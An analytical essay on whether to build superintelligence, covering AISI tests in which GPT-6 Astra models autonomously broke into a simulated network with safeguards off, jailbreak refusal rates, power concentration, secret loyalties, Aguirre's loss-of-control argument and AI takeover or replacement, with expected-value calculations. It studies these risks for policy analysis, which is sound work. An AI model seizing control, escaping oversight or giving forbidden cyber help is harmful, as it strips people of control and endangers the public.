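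Hacking provides better evidence, because testers can build a network and let an AI attack it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no deliberate weakness for the AI to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

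The attacks were also cheap, and cost less than most criminal groups would have to pay a skilled team. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions limit what we can conclude from these results. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the AI could do for someone with the unrestricted version, which members of the public don't have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

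Safeguards help but are imperfect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts that it considers risky, so the true figure could be far lower. But if millions of people could seek help with a weapon that could end civilisation, even a very low success rate would be too high.

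### Who should have access

Misuse and concentrated power call for opposite policies. Fewer people can misuse a superintelligence if access is restricted, but those who have access may be able to rule everyone else. Giving everybody access prevents a monopoly but also gives every cult and criminal a chance to do harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person or organisation that controls a superintelligence has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose also that the chance of power concentration falls from 40% with one holder to 1% with a thousand.

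| Independent holders | Catastrophic misuse | Power concentration | Broad benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 15% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1% | 35.8% |

Intermediate access gives the best result, but even that leaves a 14.5% chance of a very bad outcome. The best number of holders also depends heavily on the assumed chance that each one causes a catastrophe. If it were 1%, ten holders would be much better than a hundred. That chance would probably also rise as access widened, since the first ten holders would presumably get more careful vetting than the last nine hundred.

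Companies can soften the trade-off by letting many people use a restricted system, so that a student can ask about biology but cannot get help with a weapon. But whoever sets the restrictions keeps the unrestricted version, and safeguards on public use do not stop them from using it to stage a coup. AISI's test is a small example of this unequal access, because OpenAI and the testers could use the model that broke into the network and the public could not.

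Narrow access may not stay narrow either. Nielsen thinks other parties will also build superintelligence unless a single organisation becomes powerful enough to stop them, which would itself be an extreme concentration of power. Recent experience partly supports him. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the leading ones on hacking by six to ten months. AISI later found a narrower gap, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Attackers already use such models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September and partly blames cheap, capable open models.

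A superintelligence might not spread in the same way. The first developer could use it to stay ahead or prevent others from building one. That would reduce misuse by outsiders but increase the danger from the developer.

### Why the estimates depend on each other

Estimating the chance of alignment and the chance of good use separately, then multiplying them, is a mistake because the same research affects both. A method that makes AI reliably obedient raises the chance of alignment, but it also gives a would-be dictator soldiers who never refuse orders. While AI remains unreliable, someone planning a coup has to worry that the machines will work against the plan or bungle it.

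Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, researchers have found a reliable way to make AI obey, so the chance of alignment is 80%, but only 50% of aligned systems lead to broad benefit. In the other, they have not. The chance of alignment is 20%, and 80% of aligned systems lead to broad benefit, because nobody trusts them enough to build a regime on them. The true chance of broad benefit is

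0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.28.

Averaging each factor separately gives a 50% chance of alignment and a 65% chance of good use, which multiply to 32.5%. That is too high, because alignment mostly succeeds in the situation where obedience is also most useful to a dictator. The relevant figure is the chance that superintelligence leads to broad benefit given that alignment has succeeded, which here is 0.28 / 0.5, or 56%.

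The dependence also makes alignment research less valuable. If a new method raises the chance of alignment from 40% to 60% while the share of aligned systems that lead to broad benefit falls from 80% to 60%, the chance of broad benefit rises only from 32% to 36%. If the share had stayed at 80%, that chance would have risen to 48%.

Nielsen goes further and thinks much alignment work does harm overall. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped start the race to superintelligence. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but to establish overall harm he would have to show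 that the harm from speeding up the race outweighs the reduced risk of a misaligned superintelligence, and he does not measure either effect.

Some kinds of alignment would help a dictator more than others. Developers could train AI to follow instructions only within the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. Such a system would follow its designers' rules even when that meant disobeying its operator. Anthropic's training on written principles, which Kutasov and colleagues studied, is a step in this direction. But simple obedience, the kind of alignment most useful for a coup, may be easier to achieve. An obedient AI only has to work out what one person means, and can ask if it is unsure, whereas a law-abiding one also has to judge such things as whether an emergency decree is lawful.

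Misuse can also make misalignment more dangerous. A group that uses AI to take power has to give it weapons and authority, and remove the officials and soldiers who might have noticed something wrong. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, the group has already done much of what the AI would need to do to take over. An attempted coup can therefore end in a disaster that analysts would count as failed alignment, even though people with bad intentions made it possible.

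### Whether anyone would stay in control

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) doubts that the small group could rule through its AI, as assumed so far. He argues that a superintelligence would absorb power from the people who built it rather than give them power as a tool would. He lists five requirements for meaningful human control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

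He has three arguments that people would lose this control. First, controlling a superintelligence would put them in a contest with something faster and more capable than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be too fast, and its thinking too complex, for people to have much meaningful control over it. Third, companies and governments in a race would keep handing it more decisions, because those that waited for human approval would fall behind.

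Aguirre's argument about perfect alignment compares the people in charge to a chief executive who operates much more slowly than the company. If AI runs at 100 times human speed, as in his earlier illustration, the company does more than a month of round-the-clock work while the chief executive sleeps for eight hours. By morning it has made thousands of decisions, many of which depend on one another. The executive can read a summary, but the company writes it. Reversing the decisions might be legally possible and still ruin the firm.

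If Aguirre is right, the winner of a race for superintelligence doesn't get the power it was racing for. In issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2025) describes this prospect as one in which people survive but have "unwittingly disempowered and defanged the human species".

His argument adds a fourth outcome, loss of control, to the cases in which alignment succeeds. The earlier split was 60% broad benefit, 25% power concentration and 15% catastrophic misuse. If would-be rulers lost control to their AI in 40% of the power concentration cases, ten percentage points would move from power concentration to loss of control. The argument also applies to elected governments, which would be just as slow as dictators. Applying the same 40% to broad benefit would move another 24 points, leaving 36% broad benefit, 15% power concentration, 15% catastrophic misuse and 34% loss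 of control.

How much the risk of misuse or concentrated power counts against trying to build superintelligence depends on what losing control of it would be like. A superintelligence that kept doing what people would have wanted might run the world well, although many people would object to having no say. For people living under a dictator, it might not matter much whether the dictator or the dictator's AI made the decisions.

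There are also good reasons to think Aguirre overstates the loss. His definition of control is demanding. Someone who cannot follow a system's reasoning but can still shut it down fails one of his five requirements but keeps a great deal of power. People often direct things they don't understand, as when a patient chooses between treatments without knowing much biochemistry. Above all, if the operators want to stay in charge, an AI aligned with them should help them do so. It could slow down, explain the important choices and wait for an answer.

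Aguirre's argument about competition is the best response to this. An AI that waits for its operators' approval is less useful in a race than one that doesn't, so the operators may tell it to stop asking. Loss of control is therefore a serious possibility in a race, but much less likely in a project without rivals, which would have time to wait. Such a project is probably more likely to lead to concentrated power.

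### Defences, checks and shared ownership

Superintelligence could also help people defend themselves, as today's AI already does in computer security. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI lets people find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In one month, programmers fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system alone. If defenders repair every weakness before attackers can use it, access to powerful AI does much less harm.

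Attackers may still benefit more for a while. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from another NCSC official that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, unlike a criminal, has to worry that letting an AI change its network could break something patients depend on. Biology is probably harder to defend than software, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly.

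Nielsen considers the defensive reply the best one that sceptics have. Societies have usually allowed new technology and dealt with problems as they appeared, and he grants that this has worked thousands of times. He also suggests that people in 5000 BCE, if told that individuals would gain a thousand times as much destructive power, would have predicted ruin and not foreseen the rule of law or the separation of powers. But he doubts that society can adapt fast enough to superintelligence, which might find dangerous technologies within years, when institutions took millennia to develop. He would like more people to work on public institutions and defences outside the AI companies, but says he doesn't see a complete plan.

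Such defences do little against a coup by those who control the AI, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose checks on the developers. AI companies would train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties, and share the most advanced ones with several independent bodies. Governments would buy AI for their armed forces and other vital services from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect all of them. These checks seem sensible and fairly cheap. But the people who would have to introduce them are often the people they would restrain, and the checks would have to be in place before anyone has enough power to refuse them.

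Broad ownership is another possible check. If every citizen owned a share of a superintelligence's profits, people whose jobs had disappeared would still have an income. But owning a share of the profits wouldn't give citizens control over the AI, and a ruler with an automated army could cancel the payments. Shared control would offer more protection. A project could require the consent of several governments, courts or elected bodies before anyone changed the AI's goals or used it for military purposes. This would reduce the danger of concentration without giving more people the ability to cause a catastrophe on their own, so it partly avoids the trade-off over access. But it would also slow decisions, which is harder to accept during a race.

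### How much of the danger tools would bring anyway

Building only AI tools would not remove these dangers. The models AISI tested already exist, as do the cheap models used in the attacks the NCSC has seen. A government could automate much of its army and police with AI well short of superintelligence, and a company could build a hidden loyalty into that AI. Risks that exist with or without superintelligence cancel out in the comparison, so only the risk it adds counts against trying to build it.

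How much of the risk is shared depends on which tools the baseline allows. If a world used AI to design medicines but kept people in its army and civil service, those people could still refuse an order. Allowing autonomous weapons under one commander would remove that protection, even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

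## Assigning values to the outcomes

In the earlier examples, a world that keeps to tools had an invented value of 40. To choose a better figure, an estimator has to decide what the numbers mean, and then assign values to some futures for which people's estimates differ by a factor of billions.

### A scale built from gambles

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define such a scale in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* by comparing gambles with certainties. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. With extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future at 100, every other future can be scored the same way. A tool-only world worth 40 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. If an attempt to build superintelligence could end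 only in one of those two ways, it would therefore be better than the tool-only world only if its chance of reaching the best feasible future were above 40%.

Anyone can estimate their own figure by changing the odds. Someone who thinks a guaranteed tool-only world is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction values it above 50. A person can think a gamble is better and still refuse to take it because they believe it is wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

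Moorhouse and MacAskill use "best feasible future" to mean one at the 99.99th percentile, so only one future in ten thousand would turn out better. Analysts have to score both options against the same future. If they scored the tool-only world against the best that tools could achieve, and the attempt against the best that superintelligence could achieve, a score of 80 would mean different things in each case. At the other end of the scale, extinction is worth 0 only if nothing of moral value takes humanity's place.

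Some moral views don't fit the scale, which requires people to rank any two gambles consistently. Some people think that certain futures can't be compared. Others think that no benefit could justify even the smallest risk of extinction, so they can reject the attempt to build superintelligence without calculating anything.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the average value of the future if it does. MacAskill illustrates the model with figures close to his own views, 0.8 for Surviving and 10% of the best feasible future for Flourishing. The expected future is then worth

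0.8 × 10 = 8.

If people removed every threat to survival, the future would be worth 1 × 10 = 10, a gain of 2. If they made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, it would be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, a gain of 72. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

An estimate about superintelligence can't use these figures directly. Surviving covers every cause of near-total loss, including engineered pandemics, so the remaining 20% is not the chance that an attempt at superintelligence fails. Flourishing averages over futures with and without superintelligence. An estimator needs one pair of figures for the attempt and another for the tool-only world. The estimator also risks double counting, because MacAskill puts AI takeovers that destroy nearly all value under Surviving, but puts milder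 takeovers and futures full of suffering under Flourishing.

The two factors also affect each other. In one of his examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 and a 38% risk. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The future they have saved therefore has an expected value of only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9, compared with an average of 10 across the two worlds. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence might prevent catastrophe mostly in badly run worlds, where much of the future's potential value would still be lost.

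A ban could also lower Flourishing directly. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5% less valuable. This government would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it could be. If Barnett is right that a long ban would need intrusive surveillance everywhere, enforcing it could make the future less valuable in a similar way.

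### How hard it is to reach a very good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, there is no war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Many people would put this close to 100. Those people hold what Moorhouse and MacAskill call an easygoing view, on which many different futures are nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are instead fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They also argue that a good future can lose most of its value through a single flaw that its inhabitants never notice.

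In one of their examples, an aligned superintelligence runs an economy with vast numbers of conscious AI workers, whom people own like software. If the workers matter morally and greatly outnumber people, most of the possible value could be lost, even though every human might be delighted. Giving the workers full voting rights might also be a mistake, at least for anyone who thinks human values are especially important, because they would soon outvote everyone else.

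The two authors explain the damage from a single flaw by treating value as the product of several factors. A future that scores 94%, 98%, 3%, 89%, 99% and 87% on six factors averages 78%, but the product of its scores is only 2%. Their simplest model has five factors, each scored at random between 0% and 100%. The average future then has a total score of 3%, while the best one in a thousand score 48% or more. If 48% counts as the score of the best feasible future, the average future is worth about 6.5 on the scale of 100.

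That average is low partly because the factors are assumed to be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would score one-sixth, or 17%. Value also may not multiply at all. Someone with chronic pain and an otherwise excellent life has lost a great deal, but few people would say they had lost 97% of their life's value.

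In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill reply to their own pessimism about reaching an excellent future. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. Likewise, even if only a narrow range of futures is excellent, people might reach one by aiming for it.

The two authors doubt that most people will come to see what is right and act on it. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people who start with different values might reason their way further apart. Others might learn what is right and not care. Getting richer may not make people much more generous, either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

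They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with happy minds. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Superintelligence could help by making contracts that nobody can break, which the tool-only world might lack. But trade can't help if a dictator has excluded everyone with good values. It can also go badly wrong if some groups extort others by threatening to create things their victims find abhorrent.

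MacAskill used to think that a future in which humanity survives would on average be worth less than 1% of the best feasible one. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. If he is even roughly right, an analyst should not give a score of 100 to every future in which an aligned superintelligence brings broad benefit, because most of those futures would be good but flawed.

### Whether value keeps growing with resources

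The value of the tool-only world depends most on whether a bigger civilisation is always better. On some views, including the simplest form of utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, so the billionth star surrounded by happy lives adds as much as the first. On other views, more happy lives add very little after a certain point.

To compare the two, let *n* be the amount of good in a future, with *n* = 1 for a common-sense utopia around a single star. One curve that levels off is

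value = 100 × *n* / (*n* + 0.25).

This gives the common-sense utopia a value of 80, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate such views. They count about 10<sup>22</sup> stars in 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. The table assumes the best feasible future makes ideal use of all these stars, and an ideal society does no more good per star than the common-sense utopia.

| Future | Value if it grows in proportion | Value if it levels off |
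|---|---|---|
| Tool-only world with a quarter of the utopia's good | 2.5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 50 |
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 80 |
| Ideal society across the Milky Way | 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Almost 100 |
| Best feasible future | 100 | 100 |

If value grows in proportion, a tool-only world that never spreads beyond the solar system is worth practically nothing, however pleasant it is. An attempt at superintelligence with a one-in-a-million chance of the best feasible future and no outcome worse than extinction is worth 0.0001, which is far more. Even near-certain extinction would not reverse the result, because extinction is hardly any worse than the tool-only world; only outcomes worse than extinction could reverse it. The result also assumes that tools will never take people to other galaxies. As with the forum essay's stagnating civilisation, even a small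 chance that they eventually would makes the tool-only world far harder to beat.

If further gains add less and less value, the tool-only world can be worth a large share of what success is worth. If that world is worth 50 on a scale where extinction is 0 and success is 100, an attempt that might cause extinction is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%.

Common sense favours values that level off. As Forethought points out, hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. Someone whose values grow in proportion should take that gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as good. Wilkinson raises a technical difficulty as well, arguing in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that on impartial views that simply add up value, the expected value of humanity's future may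 be undefined. This happens when extreme outcomes, though very unlikely, are so large that the average never settles on a number. On such a view, if expected value is the only guide, no option is ever better than any other.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the claim that value levels off is harder to defend than it looks. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains countless other civilisations, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so value again grows almost in proportion to what humanity adds. The limit strengthens the case for the tool-only world only if it applies just to the difference that humanity makes.

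Bad things are hard to value on a curve that levels off. Suppose the same curve applies to good and bad separately. A civilisation that spans all 10<sup>22</sup> stars and goes wrong at just one of them gets 100 for the good and loses 80 for the bad, leaving 20. A tool-only world that gets 50 for its good, with a tenth as much bad as good, loses only 9, leaving 41. It seems very strange for such a world to be twice as good as a nearly perfect universe. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve gives the spacefaring civilisation almost 100. But then a universe with exactly as much bad as good is worth 0, and adding happy lives around one more star raises it to 80.

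These problems count against an easygoing view, but risking everyone's life for a one-in-a-million chance is still just as hard to accept. It seems reasonable to take both shapes seriously and check whether the decision depends on which one we use.

### Replacement by AI

Most estimates treat an AI takeover that kills everyone as worth 0. Barnett disagrees, because the AIs could build their own civilisation. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he calls such a takeover a "catastrophe of replacement", and in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) he argues that the AIs' civilisation could have value. He thinks consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, because octopuses seem to be conscious even though their last common ancestor with people was a primitive flatworm. An AI with odd goals could still get satisfaction from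 achieving them, as people do from buying luxury watches. AIs learn from human writing, so their values may not be very alien. Few people try to fill the universe with happy lives, so people may not create more value than their AI successors would.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. A stronger objection, from a commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is that if value depends on creating good lives, nearly all of it will come from those who deliberately try to create them, because trying is far more effective than producing them as a side effect. The commenter expects thoughtful people to agree more with one another about what is good than with AIs that have seized power. Even an AI trying to create good experiences might choose kinds that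 people would consider a hundred times less valuable. Barnett answers that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly.

Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, doubts there would be a civilisation at all, because AI minds might exist only in brief episodes. A third, Denkenberger, argues that AI and human futures are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same value, so a takeover would still matter enormously. Barnett replies that preventing one would probably only delay the loss of human control. But as Denkenberger points out, even a 1% chance of keeping control permanently would leave a great deal at stake.

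Some people would resist even if the AIs had rich inner lives. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes a hypothetical alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Almost everybody would want to fight back, and learning that the aliens loved art and philosophy probably wouldn't change their minds. This is good evidence that people care about humanity in particular, but it doesn't show that an alien civilisation would be worthless.

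Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI successors would be conscious and that, if they were, their civilisation would be a fifth as good as an average future in which humanity survives. These figures are invented. If the human future is worth 10, replacement by AI is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. Even someone who thinks AI successors would be just as good as people should value replacement at about 10, the value of the average human future, rather than 100. For someone who cares only about people alive today, replacement is no better than extinction.

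### Survival without control

AIs might also take over and let people live. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to people conserving giant pandas, and counts it as an existential catastrophe if the rest of the future has almost no value. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence with even slight goodwill could give humanity excellent lives using a trivial amount of its resources. People would have a tiny share of the universe and could never grow to match the AIs. The essay still counts this as a huge loss, because humanity would miss out on billions of galaxies.

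This outcome's score changes more than almost any other's depending on whether value grows in proportion to resources or levels off. A common-sense utopia for people around one star would score 10<sup>−20</sup> in the first case and 80 in the second, plus whatever the AIs' own civilisation was worth. If value levels off, people might even be better off than in the tool-only world, unless having no say over their future counts heavily against this outcome.

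It is doubtful that the AIs would be so generous. One commenter compares asking them to leave the Earth enough sunlight to asking a billionaire for a couple of dollars, which the billionaire could easily afford but still doesn't give you. Others reply that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar share of a superintelligence's resources would be enough. Another thinks AIs that cared only slightly less about people might let them die out.

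A lasting autocracy is also hard to value. We can infer little from how a small group could take control about what it would do afterwards, and Forethought notes that a permanent dictator's society could be anything from the worst possible to the best. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards the view that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a human dictator. Developers train AI to be kind and honest, whereas the people most willing to seize control of the world are likely to be unusually selfish, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. But an AI that seized power would have shown that at least part of its training had failed, and a human dictator with unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

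It is better to assign an autocracy several possible values than a single one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ruler allows a fairly good society worth 20, a 60% chance of a stunted one worth 5, and a 10% chance of a cruel one worth −50. The autocracy is then worth 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 on average. If the chance of the cruel society rose to 20% and the chance of the stunted one fell to 50%, the average would drop to −1.5, which is worse than extinction.

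### Outcomes worse than extinction

An outcome could have a negative value because of sadism or extortion, since a group that threatens to create suffering may have to carry out its threat. A society could also cause suffering through indifference, as ours does today through factory farming. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. If they are right, the value of the tool-only world could also be negative, since tools alone might not end factory farming.

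How far the scale goes below 0 can matter more than the values above it. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. Some views limit how good a future can be but not how bad, which can make the worst future thousands of times as bad as the best is good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safer one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The table uses their illustrative values, multiplied by 100, and treats the terrible future as the worst feasible one.

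| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.01 | −100 | 5 | 60 |
| Limits on both | 80 | −100 | 77 | 60 |
| Limit on good only | 80 | −1,000,000 | 77 | −99,930 |

On the last view, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future cancels out the entire value of the best one.

Someone unsure which view is right might give each a third of the weight. The safer option would then be worth 53 and the riskier one about −33,000. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Someone who believes there is no limit on value could object that the gap is vastly larger on their view and so deserves more weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that one alternative method of weighting slightly favours the safer option, while another strongly favours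 the riskier one. Because nobody has found a neutral way to average the views, an estimator should calculate the result separately for each.

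## Combining the estimates in a worked example

The example below combines one set of illustrative estimates, using the scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100. Readers who disagree with an estimate can replace it and repeat the calculation.

### From the inputs to an answer

The tool-only world is worth 8, with its own risks already counted. This is lower than the 36 or 40 used in earlier examples because MacAskill estimates that the average surviving future is worth between 5 and 10. The chance that alignment is solvable is 0.7, and if it is, the chance that researchers find a method in time is 0.6. Assuming the builders use any method they have, the chance of alignment is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

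An aligned superintelligence leads to broad benefit with probability 0.6, concentrated power with probability 0.3 and catastrophic misuse with probability 0.1. Broad benefit is worth 40, because most good futures would still have serious flaws. Concentrated power, in the form of a lasting autocracy, is worth 5. Catastrophic misuse and a misaligned superintelligence are each worth 0.

An aligned superintelligence is then worth, on average,

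0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 25.5,

and the attempt is worth

0.42 × 25.5 + 0.58 × 0 = 10.71.

If the only alternative is to try now, the loss from never building superintelligence is 10.71 − 8 = 2.71. Against the ideal benchmark, the loss would be 92, or 34 times as much. Each step in the table between these two figures drops one assumption.

| What people are assumed to give up | Value | Cost of forgoing it |
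|---|---|---|
| The best feasible future, for certain | 100 | 92 |
| Broad benefit, for certain | 40 | 32 |
| An aligned superintelligence, for certain | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| An attempt that may fail | 10.71 | 2.71 |

Allowing for failed alignment removes only about 15 points here because it is the last correction applied. An analyst who applied it first would value the attempt at 42, and the estimated loss would fall by 58 points, from 92 to 34. The inputs multiply one another, so how much of the error comes from ignoring alignment depends on the order of the corrections.

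The attempt would usually turn out badly. The chance of broad benefit is 0.42 × 0.6, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases people would have been better off keeping to tools, and in 62% the result would be as bad as extinction. The attempt still has the higher expected value because broad benefit is worth five times as much as the tool-only world.

Many people would refuse that gamble, probably because they would not trade the tool-only world for an 8% chance of the best feasible future and a 92% chance of extinction. They should rate the tool-only world above 8, but they shouldn't also make a deduction for risk at the end, because the scale already reflects their attitude to gambles.

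### The break-even probability

The attempt and the tool-only world are equally good when the chance of alignment is

8 / 25.5 = 31%.

If *T* is the value of the tool-only world, *A* the average value of an aligned superintelligence and *M* that of a misaligned one, the break-even probability is (*T* − *M*) / (*A* − *M*), provided *A* is greater than *M*. In this example, *M* is 0. If researchers have a 60% chance of finding an alignment method if one exists, the probability that one exists must be above 52% for the attempt to be worthwhile.

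Governments use the same idea for ordinary spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging proposals, calls the break-even figure a switching value and tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives an example of an imaginary project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The project stops being worthwhile if the investment rises above £2.582 million, an overrun of 29%. In the superintelligence example, the answer changes if the true chance of alignment is 25% lower than the estimate. Officials can use records of past projects to judge how likely a 29% overrun is, but there are no comparable records for judging an error in the chance of alignment.

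The other inputs have break-even values too. Each figure in the last column below assumes that the rest stay the same.

| Input | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of alignment | 42% | 31% |
| Chance of broad benefit, if aligned* | 60% | 42% |
| Value of broad benefit | 40 | 29.2 |
| Value of a lasting autocracy | 5 | −16.5 |
| Value of a misaligned superintelligence | 0 | −4.7 |
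| Value of the tool-only world | 8 | 10.7 |

*Concentrated power stays three times as likely as catastrophic misuse.

Several of these are uncomfortably close to the values used. If misaligned superintelligence led, on average, to a future slightly worse than extinction, forgoing superintelligence would be a gain. If AI successors were instead worth 1, as in an earlier example, the attempt would be worth 0.58 more and the loss from forgoing it would be 3.29.

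### Changing one input at a time

Suppose autocracy is worth −20, perhaps because a ruler is as likely to allow a society worth 10 as a cruel one worth −50. The attempt is then worth 0.42 × (24 − 6) = 7.56, and people gain 0.44 by forgoing it.

A rarer and worse outcome could have a bigger effect. If one percentage point of the misalignment risk led to a future worth −271 instead of 0, the attempt would lose its entire advantage. HM Treasury warns that the usual ways of stating a range often miss such tail risks, because a range covering 90% of outcomes can exclude the most important one.

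The value of the tool-only world matters just as much. If that world is worth 15, people gain 4.29 by forgoing superintelligence. If it is worth close to 0, as on views where value grows in proportion to the number of stars people settle, they lose about 10.7, unless some outcome is far worse than extinction. For example, if autocracy is worth −100, the attempt is worth 0.42 × (24 − 30) = −2.52, so people gain by forgoing it.

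Economists' estimates also depend on how quickly further gains lose their value. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop, using a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but may kill everyone first. With one common formula for the benefit of extra income, people should accept a 33% risk of death. With formulas in which extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. Changing only the formula therefore raises the required chance of survival from 67% to at least 98%.

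Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points is worth 2.55, almost as much as the total loss from never building superintelligence, so safety research could be very valuable. *Economic Growth in the Age of Transformative AI* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety.

### Adding the choice to wait

So far the only choices have been now and never. Suppose that a delay would raise the chance that researchers find a method from 0.6 to 0.9, and therefore the chance of alignment to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. People make the attempt only if they have solved alignment, and otherwise keep to tools. This policy is worth

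0.63 × 25.5 + 0.37 × 8 = 19.03.

The loss from never building superintelligence is now 11.03, about four times as much as before, because people give up a better option. If the builders cannot tell whether they have solved alignment and always go ahead, waiting is worth only 0.63 × 25.5 = 16.07.

| When people try | Always go ahead | Go ahead only if alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.71 | 15.35 |
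| After the delay | 16.07 | 19.03 |

Builders who could recognise failure today would gain 4.64 without waiting, nearly as much as builders who cannot would gain from the delay. Perfect recognition also removes the break-even probability, because any chance of success makes it worth keeping the option open, as long as an aligned superintelligence is worth more than the tool-only world.

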